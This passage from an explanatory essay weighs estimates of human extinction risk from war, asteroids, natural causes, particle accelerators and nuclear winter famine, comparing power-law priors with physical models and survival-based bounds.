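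We can also rule out the most extreme curves because humanity has survived. In the Conflict Catalog analysis, the 95th percentile of the 111 fits was a 5.02% chance of extinction a year. At that rate, Grilo points out, humanity would have had only a 3.61 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. But the chance of surviving those six centuries is 94% at an annual risk of 10⁻⁴ and practically 100% at 10⁻¹⁴, so our survival hardly helps us choose between Clare's answer and Grilo's.

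The absence of enormous wars is not much more informative. From Grilo's numbers, the power law implies about a 0.08% chance each year of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, which would leave an 85% chance of no such war between 1816 and 2014. If one did occur, it would be strong evidence for the power law, because the median of Grilo's hundred curves gives it a yearly chance of only 3.47 × 10⁻⁸, about 24,000 times lower.

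Without such a catastrophe, we would learn little about which curve is right from another century of ordinary wars. The evidence has to come from what particular weapons can do and who would survive them. Greenblatt made this point with asteroids. They have killed so few people in the past two centuries that Grilo's method would put the chance of an impact killing a billion people near zero, regardless of what astronomers had found.

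## Asteroids and particle accelerators

Greenblatt used the example of asteroids to argue that either people often make enormous updates from astronomically low priors when they have other kinds of evidence, or Grilo's method gives a very bad prior for asteroids.

Neither of them ran the calculation, but we can estimate how wrong a near-zero answer would be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite an estimate that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth once every 500,000 years on average. NASA estimated in 1992 that an object between 1 and 10 km across could kill a quarter of humanity. Newberry (2021) uses that figure in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* but stresses its uncertainty. These two estimates imply that the yearly chance of an impact that kills a billion people is around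 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the method had given 10⁻¹³, astronomers would have needed a Bayes factor of 20 million, or 24 bits, to correct it.

They could easily supply it, because the record of deaths contains almost no evidence on the question. The chance of seeing no such impacts in two centuries is 99.96% if they happen every 500,000 years and 100% if they never happen, so two centuries without one favor "never" by a Bayes factor of only 1.0004. An estimate of 10⁻¹³ would have come from the shape of the fitted curve, not from the deaths.

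Grilo replied that extrapolations become less reliable the further they go beyond the data. He guessed that asteroids killed fewer than 800 people in the worst of the last 200 years, which is less than one ten-millionth of humanity. Extinction is at least seven orders of magnitude beyond that, but only about 2.5 beyond the worst year of war. The war record is therefore more informative than the asteroid record, but still not informative enough. Grilo's own curves agreed closely on the known wars, yet differed by nine orders of magnitude when extrapolated 2.5 orders of magnitude beyond them.

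He also replied that physical models put the risk of extinction from asteroids and comets at about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, a third of his prior for war, and that his method would therefore have been roughly right. But Greenblatt had asked about a billion deaths, for which the method would be wrong by a factor of millions. Any method that gives nearly zero for every enormous disaster will be right about the nearly impossible ones, so being right about extinction from asteroids is little evidence that the method works.

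### Counting rocks instead of deaths

Astronomers can measure the risk from asteroids without data on deaths. They estimate how many objects of each size cross the Earth's path and how often one should hit. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, did this for asteroids at least 140 m across, using a model of the whole near-Earth population. They found that such an impact is more likely than a given person being struck by lightning.

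The physical approach also uses power laws. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, takes the number of near-Earth asteroids more than D kilometres across to be

1148 × D⁻²·³⁵⁴

For a diameter of 10 km, the formula gives five near-Earth asteroids, and astronomers have found four. For 100 km, it gives about 0.02, and there are none. The largest known, Ganymed, is about 35 km across. Astronomers can check the formula this way because an asteroid that will hit in a thousand years is already in orbit, but the wars at the far end of a curve for war deaths haven't happened, so nobody can check that part of the curve.

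Craters on the Moon provide a second check. Salotti uses two models of how often craters of different sizes form to extrapolate that an object about 100 km across would hit the Earth between 0.03 and 0.37 times in a billion years. His extrapolation from near-Earth asteroids gives 0.033, which is encouragingly close to the low end of that range. However, all the giant impact basins on the Moon are more than three billion years old, and impacts of that size may have been much more common then.

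These are long-run averages. Once astronomers have searched the sky, they can replace the average century with the next one:

| Diameter of object | Chance of impact in an average century | Chance in the next century | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 km (asteroids) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 24 times |
| 10 km or more (asteroids) | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million | 100 times |
| About 100 km | 1 in 27 million to 1 in 330 million | 1 in 450 billion (comets only) | 1,400 to 17,000 times |

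The first two rows are Ord's estimates, as Newberry reports them, and the last comes from Salotti. Astronomers have tracked more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km across, and very probably all those over 10 km. Newberry puts the cost at about $600 million. Finding none on course to hit us is strong evidence that the risk is low, because the observations would have been different if one were. Readly's *A new study suggests we’re safe from big impacts* (2023) describes a calculation by Oscar Fuentes-Muñoz and his colleagues that extends the forecast for the known kilometre-sized asteroids from one century to ten, and again finds an impact unlikely. The asteroid researcher Phil Bland cautioned that the calculation covers neither the undiscovered 5% nor comets.

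### Why Ord and Salotti differ by a factor of 450,000

Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million over the next century. Salotti's probability of extinction over the same period is 2.2 × 10⁻¹², nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Ord's figures are rough, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude".

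Much of the difference comes from how large Ord and Salotti think an asteroid must be to threaten humanity's survival. Ord sets the threshold at 10 km, about the size of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Salotti thinks an impact of that size would kill huge numbers of people but leave safe places on Earth, so he sets the threshold at 100 km. An asteroid that large, arriving at 30 km a second, would release enough energy to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans.

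Salotti then sets near-Earth asteroids aside. None is that large today, and a new one would usually take millions of years to drift into a dangerous orbit. He expects centuries of warning, which he thinks would be enough time to settle Mars. That leaves long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to go round the Sun and would give less than six years' warning. He estimates that about 1.5 giant comets have orbits that cross the Earth's, that each returns about every 165,000 years, and that each return has a 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of ending in a collision. The chance of an impact in the next hundred years is therefore

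1.5 × (100 ÷ 165,000) × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹².

Salotti uses the same number for the probability of extinction because he doubts that anything could be done in so short a time. He discusses underground cities with geothermal power and artificial light, but expects them to fail eventually for lack of water, spare parts or cooperation. He says the result could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. He also mentions that the solar system could enter a region dense with small bodies, which would raise the threat by several orders of magnitude.

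Ord's estimate of 1 in a million is harder to reconstruct. Even if every impact by an asteroid of 10 km or more ended humanity, those impacts would contribute only 1 in 150 million. The rest must come from comets, smaller asteroids or an allowance for error. Newberry reports that comets plausibly add about as much risk of a catastrophic impact as the remaining asteroids, which makes the combined chance roughly 1 in 60,000. If 6% of those impacts caused civilisation to collapse permanently, the total would be 1 in a million.

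The two estimates could both be right, since one counts permanent collapse and the other only extinction. Grilo doubts that this difference can explain a gap of six orders of magnitude. It could only if impacts that nearly everyone thinks humanity would survive had a substantial chance of permanently ruining its future, which astronomers cannot measure. Newberry assumes, for his calculation, that an impact of 10 km or more has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction. Multiplying Ord's 1 in 150 million by 1% gives 1 in 15 billion per century, only about 30 times Salotti's figure.

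The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can reliably estimate the chance that an asteroid of the dinosaur-killing size is heading for us, but have no data on whether humanity would manage to deflect it. Since the chance that people fail to stop or survive an impact cannot be more than one, the rate of impacts is still a ceiling on the risk, however badly we judge the human response. Grilo's and Clare's estimates for war have no such ceiling, because nobody can count the enormous wars to come.

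### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

Asteroids are only one natural danger, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cover all of them at once by asking how high the natural extinction risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years.

Suppose the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ. The probability of surviving for t years is then

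P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt).

If μ were 1 in 1,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e⁻²⁰⁰, which is zero for all practical purposes. To find the highest rate that is still believable, we decide how improbable our survival is allowed to be and solve for μ. If we allow 1 chance in 10, then

μ = ln(10) ÷ 200,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 87,000 a year. If we insist on ruling out only the rates at which our survival would have been a one-in-a-million fluke, the limit is ln(1,000,000) ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. In the terms used earlier, our survival favors a negligible natural risk over a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 by a Bayes factor of about 10, and over one of 1 in 14,000 by about a million. Starting the clock two million years ago, with the genus *Homo*, tightens the first limit to 1 in 870,000.

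In an interview for AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord argued that the natural risk of extinction can't be as high as 1% a century. If it were, our chance of surviving the past 2,000 centuries would have been about 1 in 500 million.

These are upper limits, not estimates. As with the six centuries of war deaths, our survival can't help us choose between two low rates, such as 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Other records suggest that the true rate is well below the looser limits. Fossils imply at most about 1.8 extinctions per million years for a typical mammal species, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and there have been only five major mass extinctions in the last 541 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions seem to be an exception. On one recent estimate they happen every 17,000 years, which would put the extinction rate close to the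 limit of 1 in 14,000 a year if each were likely to kill everyone. But people lived through the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, the largest in two million years, and archaeologists have found evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

### Observers who can only find themselves alive

Nobody could have discovered that humans were extinct. If it always takes 200,000 years to develop science, every species that dates its own fossils will find that it has survived for at least 200,000 years, whether its world was safe or it was very lucky. Some researchers call this effect the anthropic shadow.

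*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model, in which a catastrophe has some chance of happening and humans have some chance of surviving it. If a catastrophe strikes 50 of 100 planets and the human line survives on one in ten of those, scientists appear on the 50 planets that escaped and on 5 that were struck. Only 9% of these 55 groups find a catastrophe in their past, although the real frequency was 50%, so they would tend to underestimate the danger.

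Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limit. Suppose science depends on one lucky step, such as a mutation that makes language possible, which takes a million years on average. Suppose also that the world is so dangerous that species like ours last only about 1,000 years. The few that take the step before dying out will typically look back on about 1,000 years of history, far less than our 200,000. In this model, even an extremely slow path to science moves the limit only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

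The reply fails if science always takes the same amount of time to develop, because our past survival would then be no evidence about the natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible. At a rate of one extinction every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be one in hundreds of millions, and they see no reason to think that an unusually quick path to science would be even less likely. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe, which suggests that the time needed to develop science isn't fixed. Records of other mammals and of ancient mass extinctions are also less affected by this problem, because what happened to other species has little bearing on whether we are here to study it.

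Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, found another way to account for the fact that we could only have found ourselves on a surviving planet. Their argument applies to disasters that would destroy whole planets. If such disasters were frequent, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, which is evidence that such disasters are not frequent.

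Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and disputes that the shadow biases estimates from the historical record at all. The answer depends largely on whether we may treat our own existence as evidence. Suppose a scientist on one of the planets finds no catastrophes in its past and wonders whether they strike half of the planets or only one in a hundred. If she counts her existence as evidence, as one would count a patient's survival as evidence about an operation, she compares the chances that a planet produces scientists with a quiet past. These are 50% in the first case and 99% in the second, which gives a Bayes factor of about 2 in favor of the lower rate, and the original formula needs no correction. If she takes the existence of scientists for granted, the chances of a quiet past become 91% and 99.9%, and the factor drops to 1.1. For catastrophes that nobody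 survives, it drops to exactly 1.

Even if the limit is sound, it covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. People 100,000 years ago faced asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, but not nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, so their survival is not evidence about those newer dangers. For a natural danger that modern conditions might have made worse, the limit can still be used to calculate how large the increase must be to justify a higher estimate. Claiming that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year would require evidence that air travel, crowded cities and other modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by 870 on the strictest limit.

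Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. Their support for this is much weaker than for their limit on natural risk, because it rests on a politician's recollection and an assumption. They take President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even, and assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction through its effect on the climate. Multiplying the two gives a risk more than four times their loosest limit.

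### When the safety argument may be wrong

Unlike the estimate for asteroids, the estimate of extinction risk from particle accelerators rests entirely on theory. Colliders such as the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth, shift the universe into a lower-energy state that no life could survive, or produce a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself.

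Physicists answered that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar and often more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. A 1999 analysis used this fact to put the risk from strangelets at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the risk from black holes at the LHC.

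Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should adopt such a number as it stands. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the report claims a risk of 10⁻⁹. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, we think a catastrophe very unlikely, and again say 1 in 1,000. Then

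P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The result is a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so replacing 10⁻⁹ with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the result.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the top journals. Hospitals get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill. The flaw can also be in the model or the underlying theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactivity heats it from within.

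The strangelet analysis for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis was meant to bound. The analysis did have a flaw. When the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that observers would find their own planet intact even in a universe where such disasters were common.

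Adding independent arguments helps. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three for the LHC's safety. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a billion. But the chance that all three fail can't be lower than the chance of a mistake they share, and the same limit applies to ten experts who ran the same simulation.

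### Ignorance is not five per cent

The formula's second unknown is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that it is harder to estimate than the first. They calculate that if society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%, given 6.5 billion people alive and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed. They call it overly bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument.

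A flaw in a proof of safety only returns us to what we would have believed without the proof. It doesn't make the thing dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw they had found, their new upper limit on the risk from accelerators was 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the old one. One case can't show how often an unsound argument has a true conclusion, but it does show that this can happen.

titotal describes the underlying mistake with an imaginary friend, Ed, who is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, and Ed is too high by a factor of 700. He has treated his ignorance about the volcano as if it were a fact about the volcano.

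titotal finds the same habit in an argument about asteroid deflection. The argument holds that it would be overconfident to put the chance of someone deliberately steering an asteroid into the Earth below 1 in 10,000 this century. But very few people want to kill billions, such a mission would need the cooperation of dozens or hundreds of them, and it is much harder to hit the Earth than to miss it. titotal's conclusion that the chance is lower is also a judgement, but it is a judgement about people and orbits, whereas the original figure came only from a wish not to sound too sure.

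Ord and colleagues accept part of this when they consider the objection that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous. This knowledge about pencils is a reason for a tiny P(X|not A). Strangelets have a proposed mechanism, so the value should be higher for them. How much higher depends on whether strange matter is stable, what charge it carries and whether a collider could make it, and physicists' models of its properties differed widely.

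For asteroids the second term is much easier to estimate, because other evidence is available. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Salotti's treatment of the present sky is badly wrong, and that, if it is, the highest long-run rate from lunar craters applies, 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ a century. The overall probability of a giant impact is then about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 170 times his figure but still less than one in a billion.

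Grilo's prior for war has no such second source. As the weighted averages of war models showed, even a small weight on a high-risk model raises the estimate far above 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the formula doesn't determine how high the risk in that model should be.

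## Nuclear war and the famine after it

For nuclear war, researchers can build a second model from physics and agriculture. In it, a war begins, warheads set cities on fire, soot rises into the stratosphere, the Earth cools, crops fail, people starve, and eventually the last survivors die. Scientists have studied some of these steps for forty years and others hardly at all.

Clare thought old wars were a poor guide to new ones, partly because of nuclear weapons. In the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo accepts that the capacity to wage war has grown over the centuries, but thinks it has shrunk or stayed level in recent decades. His main evidence is that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962.

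### What a first strike could destroy

The figures come from Kyungwon Suh's dataset of the strategic warheads each country could deliver in one strike. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike*, the calculation converts the warheads into "equivalent megatons", a unit that allows for small warheads being more destructive for their size, and counts 51.8 km² of ruined buildings for each equivalent megaton. On this measure, the destroyable area fell from about 601,000 km² to 65,200 km². Grilo points out that the largest strike any one country could make, Russia's, would cover only about 3.4% of the world's urban land.

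A fall of 89% is a factor of nine, or about three bits, which is small next to the eight orders of magnitude between Grilo's prior and Ord's figure for nuclear war. The comparison also starts from the wrong year. Grilo fitted his curves to wars since 1816 or 1400, and the area was zero for most of that time. Clare's objection is that the area has since risen from zero to 65,200 km², and a higher peak in between doesn't change that.

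The dataset may underestimate the area that warheads could destroy. By its rule, a 200-kiloton warhead would destroy about 18 km². The Arms Control Association's *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* scales up from the damage at Hiroshima and gets about 78 km², with fire possibly burning twice that area. Using the larger estimate would also raise the figure for 1962, so the percentage fall would be much the same. But according to Our World in Data, the series covers only 1945 to 2010, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that essentially all nuclear states are now modernising or expanding their stockpiles.

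This has little effect on the risk of extinction, because even the larger areas would leave most of the world's cities standing and nearly all of its farmland untouched. If a nuclear war threatens people in countries that weren't attacked, it does so mainly through smoke.

### How many warheads, and on what

Grilo built his inside view by multiplying three probabilities. The first is the yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war. In January 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 29% chance of this happening before 2050. Spread evenly over 26 years, that comes to

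1 − (1 − 0.29)^(1/26) ≈ 1.31% a year.

The historical rate is almost the same as the forecasters' figure, since the United States used nuclear weapons in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023, or 1.27%. The two figures aren't independent, because the forecasters knew the historical record.

The second is the chance that such a war leaves the world unable to grow enough food, which depends first on how many warheads explode. The Metaculus forecasters gave a 39% chance that a nuclear attack, if one happens, would involve more than 100 detonations, and an 11% chance that it would involve more than 1,000. The distribution Grilo fitted to these forecasts has a mean of about 350 detonations, out of 12,500 warheads in the world.

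*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, proposes four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It criticises earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and considers a country more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the review committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That advice is sensible for planning but less useful for estimating extinction risk, nearly all of which comes from the extreme cases.

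Targets matter as much as the number of detonations, because cities contain far more fuel than missile fields. Grilo assumed that only attacks on cities and civilians, which strategists call countervalue strikes, put soot into the stratosphere. Again following Metaculus, he took these to be 35% of detonations on average, with a wide spread. That share could be too low, because the Metaculus question mostly counts a strike as countervalue only if its main target was neither military nor industrial. A warhead aimed at an arms factory in the middle of a city therefore adds no soot in Grilo's model, although it would burn the city too.

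### Whether the soot gets high enough

Soot in the lower atmosphere settles or washes out in rain within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can block sunlight for years. In the early 1980s, a group that included Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could make noon as dark as twilight and bring freezing temperatures in summer. Later studies moderated the most extreme of these results. But climate scientists who returned to the subject after 2007 found that even today's smaller American and Russian arsenals could cool the Earth by as much as the last ice age did, or more.

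According to Ross, researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause severe cooling, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there. The dispute is between a group of mostly university scientists, including Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Brian Toon, and scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

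The dispute is clearest over a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan fought with a hundred bombs, each about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Robock's group assumed that the war would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires and got 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above 12 km, so the climate effects were much smaller. When the team started its climate model with 5 million tonnes at high altitude, it got cooling similar to Robock's.

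Grilo used two estimates of how much soot reaches the stratosphere for each kiloton of explosive yield, 31.5 tonnes and 2,150 tonnes. They differ by a factor of 68. With his average yield of 121 kilotons per warhead, we can work out how many cities would have to burn before the world could no longer feed everyone, which he puts at 84 million tonnes of soot:

| Soot estimate | Tonnes reaching the stratosphere per detonation on a city | Detonations needed for 84 million tonnes |
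|---|---|---|
| Grilo's lower estimate | 3,800 | 22,000 |
| Midpoint (geometric mean) | 31,500 | 2,700 |
| Grilo's higher estimate | 260,000 | 320 |

If the lower estimate is right, all the warheads in the world today would not be enough. But the world had more than 70,000 at the peak of the Cold War, and a richer world could afford to build that many again. If the higher estimate is right, a war much smaller than the National Academies' largest scenario could be enough. The most severe war in a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Robock and others had 4,400 detonations and produced 150 million tonnes of soot. That is about 34,000 tonnes per detonation, which is close to Grilo's midpoint.

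Grilo allowed for the disagreement by drawing the soot yield from a distribution wide enough to make both estimates plausible. Its mean is nine times its median and slightly above the higher estimate. His low extinction risk therefore does not come from adopting Los Alamos's lower estimate.

The National Academies committee did not choose between the two soot estimates either. It ran no simulations of its own, and found large uncertainties in how much flammable material modern cities contain, whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm, how high the smoke would rise, and how much of it rain would remove. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials and safety standards have changed. Experiments could help answer these physical questions, so a few good measurements might greatly shift the odds between the two estimates. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear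 war expects to publish its findings in 2027.

Ross sides with the university scientists, largely because the weapons laboratories gain from a policy that keeps a first strike credible. That is a reason to discount the laboratories' findings. If they would publish low soot figures whether or not the figures were true, their publications have a Bayes factor near one. The same test applies to the university scientists, because Ross himself writes that scientists took up the subject to educate the public about nuclear war, and foundations concerned about global catastrophes have paid for much of Robock's and Toon's recent work. Neither side's motives help us work out how high the smoke would go.

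### From soot to famine

Grilo derived his threshold of 84 million tonnes of soot from the crop results of Xia and her colleagues. In the second year after a war that put 47 million tonnes into the stratosphere, the world could supply 2,380 kilocalories per person per day. With 150 million tonnes, it could supply 1,080. People need about 1,910 on average, and a straight line between the two results crosses that level at 84 million tonnes.

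These numbers are for an optimistic case in which countries share food equally, people eat the crops now fed to livestock, and households waste nothing. If international trade in food stopped, some countries would run short at only 10 million tonnes of soot. But Xia's team also left out much of what farmers might do, such as switching to crops that tolerate cold, using greenhouses or ploughing up pasture. Grilo thinks these errors roughly cancel out.

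Deaths don't jump as soon as the food supply falls below the threshold. The recorded food supply in the Central African Republic in 2015 was 1,730 kilocalories per person a day, and malnutrition killed fewer than 3 in 10,000 people there that year. A reviewer of Grilo's work objected that this record is too low because it omits smuggled food, and that people died in World War II from actually eating only 1,700 kilocalories a day.

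Grilo ran the calculation a million times, drawing random values for each uncertain quantity. In 4.22% of the simulated nuclear wars, the world could not produce enough food for everyone. Multiplying that by the estimated 1.31% yearly chance of nuclear war gives a yearly chance of such a famine of 0.0553%, or about 1 in 1,800. If that rate held for a century, the chance of at least one would be about 5%.

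This is hard to reconcile with the curves behind Grilo's prior. The median of his hundred curves puts the yearly chance of a war killing a tenth of humanity at 3.47 × 10⁻⁸. If only one in ten of the nuclear famines he models killed that many people, the chance would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 1,600 times higher. The power law he rejects gives about 8 × 10⁻⁴, so at this level of destruction his nuclear model is closer to the power law than to the median of his curves.

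### One chance in a million

The third probability in Grilo's inside view is the chance that everyone dies if the world cannot produce enough food. He set it at one in a million. Multiplying the three gives

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

He then took the geometric mean of this figure and his prior for war, the square root of 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, and got 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year. The 5 × 10⁻⁶ that he attributes to Ord is 843,000 times higher. (The median answer from superforecasters, people with an excellent record at prediction, was close to Ord's in a forecasting tournament.)

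Grilo chose one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A reader objected that this gives the average chance of extinction in any year, whereas the calculation needs the chance after a catastrophic loss of food. One could use the same reasoning to put the risk to humans at one in a million both in an ordinary year and after a nuclear war, which would imply that nuclear war adds no risk. Grilo answered that humans are normally much safer than other mammals and would face a similar risk only once they ran short of food. He also meant the number to cover whatever he hadn't thought of, and said he would otherwise have chosen a much lower one.

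Grilo's answer explains why the two probabilities can differ, but not why he chose one in a million. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had worked with Robock, guessed that a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Grilo thinks the risk must be significantly lower at 84 million tonnes. But 84 million tonnes is the smallest amount that counts as a shortage in his model, and he uses one in a million for every war that produces more than that, including those that produce more than 150 million tonnes.

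Other values for this one input change the result as follows:

| Chance of extinction after a world food shortage | Inside view, per year | Bits above the prior for war | Geometric mean with the prior | Ordinary mean with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 | 5.93 × 10⁻¹² | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.53 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 5.93 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100 | 5.53 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 | 5.93 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

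Changing a single guess to 1 in 100 makes Grilo's inside view slightly higher than Ord's figure. Someone could therefore accept everything Grilo says about the chance of war, the number of warheads, the soot and the crops, and still agree with Ord. Research on fires and climate barely affects that guess.

As with the curves for war, the overall chance is a weighted average of different estimates. To keep it at one in a million, we would have to give less than a 1 in 10,000 chance to the view that the true figure is 1 in 100. Critics told Grilo that this is far too confident for something as hard to model as the effects of nuclear war. He replied that the human body is also hard to model, yet the chance of a person growing to 10 metres is astronomically low.

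The probability of a person 10 metres tall is low because muscle and bone could not support a body that size. Without such knowledge, a curve fitted to human heights can mislead. If men average 172 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm, a normal curve implies that we should not expect even one man of 242 cm in all of history. At least 33 people have reached that height, some of them because of medical conditions that the curve does not account for. Grilo answers that he would have fitted only the tallest people and so would not have made this mistake. Even so, the confidence about 10 metres comes from physical limits, not from a fitted curve. To be equally confident about famine, we would need to know what stops a famine from killing everybody.

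### Who would be left

With 150 million tonnes of soot, the world would still produce 57% of the food it needs. If everyone shared it equally, each person would get 1,080 kilocalories a day, less than a body uses at rest, and everyone would starve. People would not share equally, so many would eat enough to live while billions died. In Xia's results, Australia's harvest and fish catch would be 24% higher than normal in the second year. Clare found it hard to imagine World War II killing every farmer in Australia, and a famine could do so only by spreading to a country with a food surplus. Australia would still need fuel, spare parts and a working government to bring the harvest in.

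The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released around 15 billion tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as the worst war Xia modelled, and small mammals survived.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has made the most detailed study of whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. If a catastrophe killed 90% of people, destroyed much of the world's infrastructure and caused a nuclear winter, 800 million people would survive, and she thinks extinction would be very unlikely. If a worse nuclear winter combined with biological weapons killed 99.99%, 800,000 would survive, and she thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

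She argues in part that a very small group can start again. She puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, and notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Survivors would also have time to learn to farm and fish while they lived on stored food and salvaged goods.

Survivors might not learn to feed themselves in time. Rodriguez describes several European expeditions whose members starved in places where local people lived well. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers and already know how to feed themselves. She estimates that more than 50 million of them would still have the land, tools and skills to do so after a collapse, though she assumes the catastrophe doesn't change the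 climate.

She also calculates how bad the odds would have to be. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,000.

With 80 groups of 100,000 people each, the same assumption gives 45%, but it also means that a group the size of a small city would almost certainly die out.

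A shared cause would make the calculation wrong, as with the ten experts who all ran the same simulation. If there is a 1% chance that a disease or a long winter kills every group, the chance of extinction can't be lower than 1%. Rodriguez says that correlation between groups would make her figures too low. In her favour, a nuclear war would damage the two hemispheres very differently, and famine doesn't spread the way a virus does.

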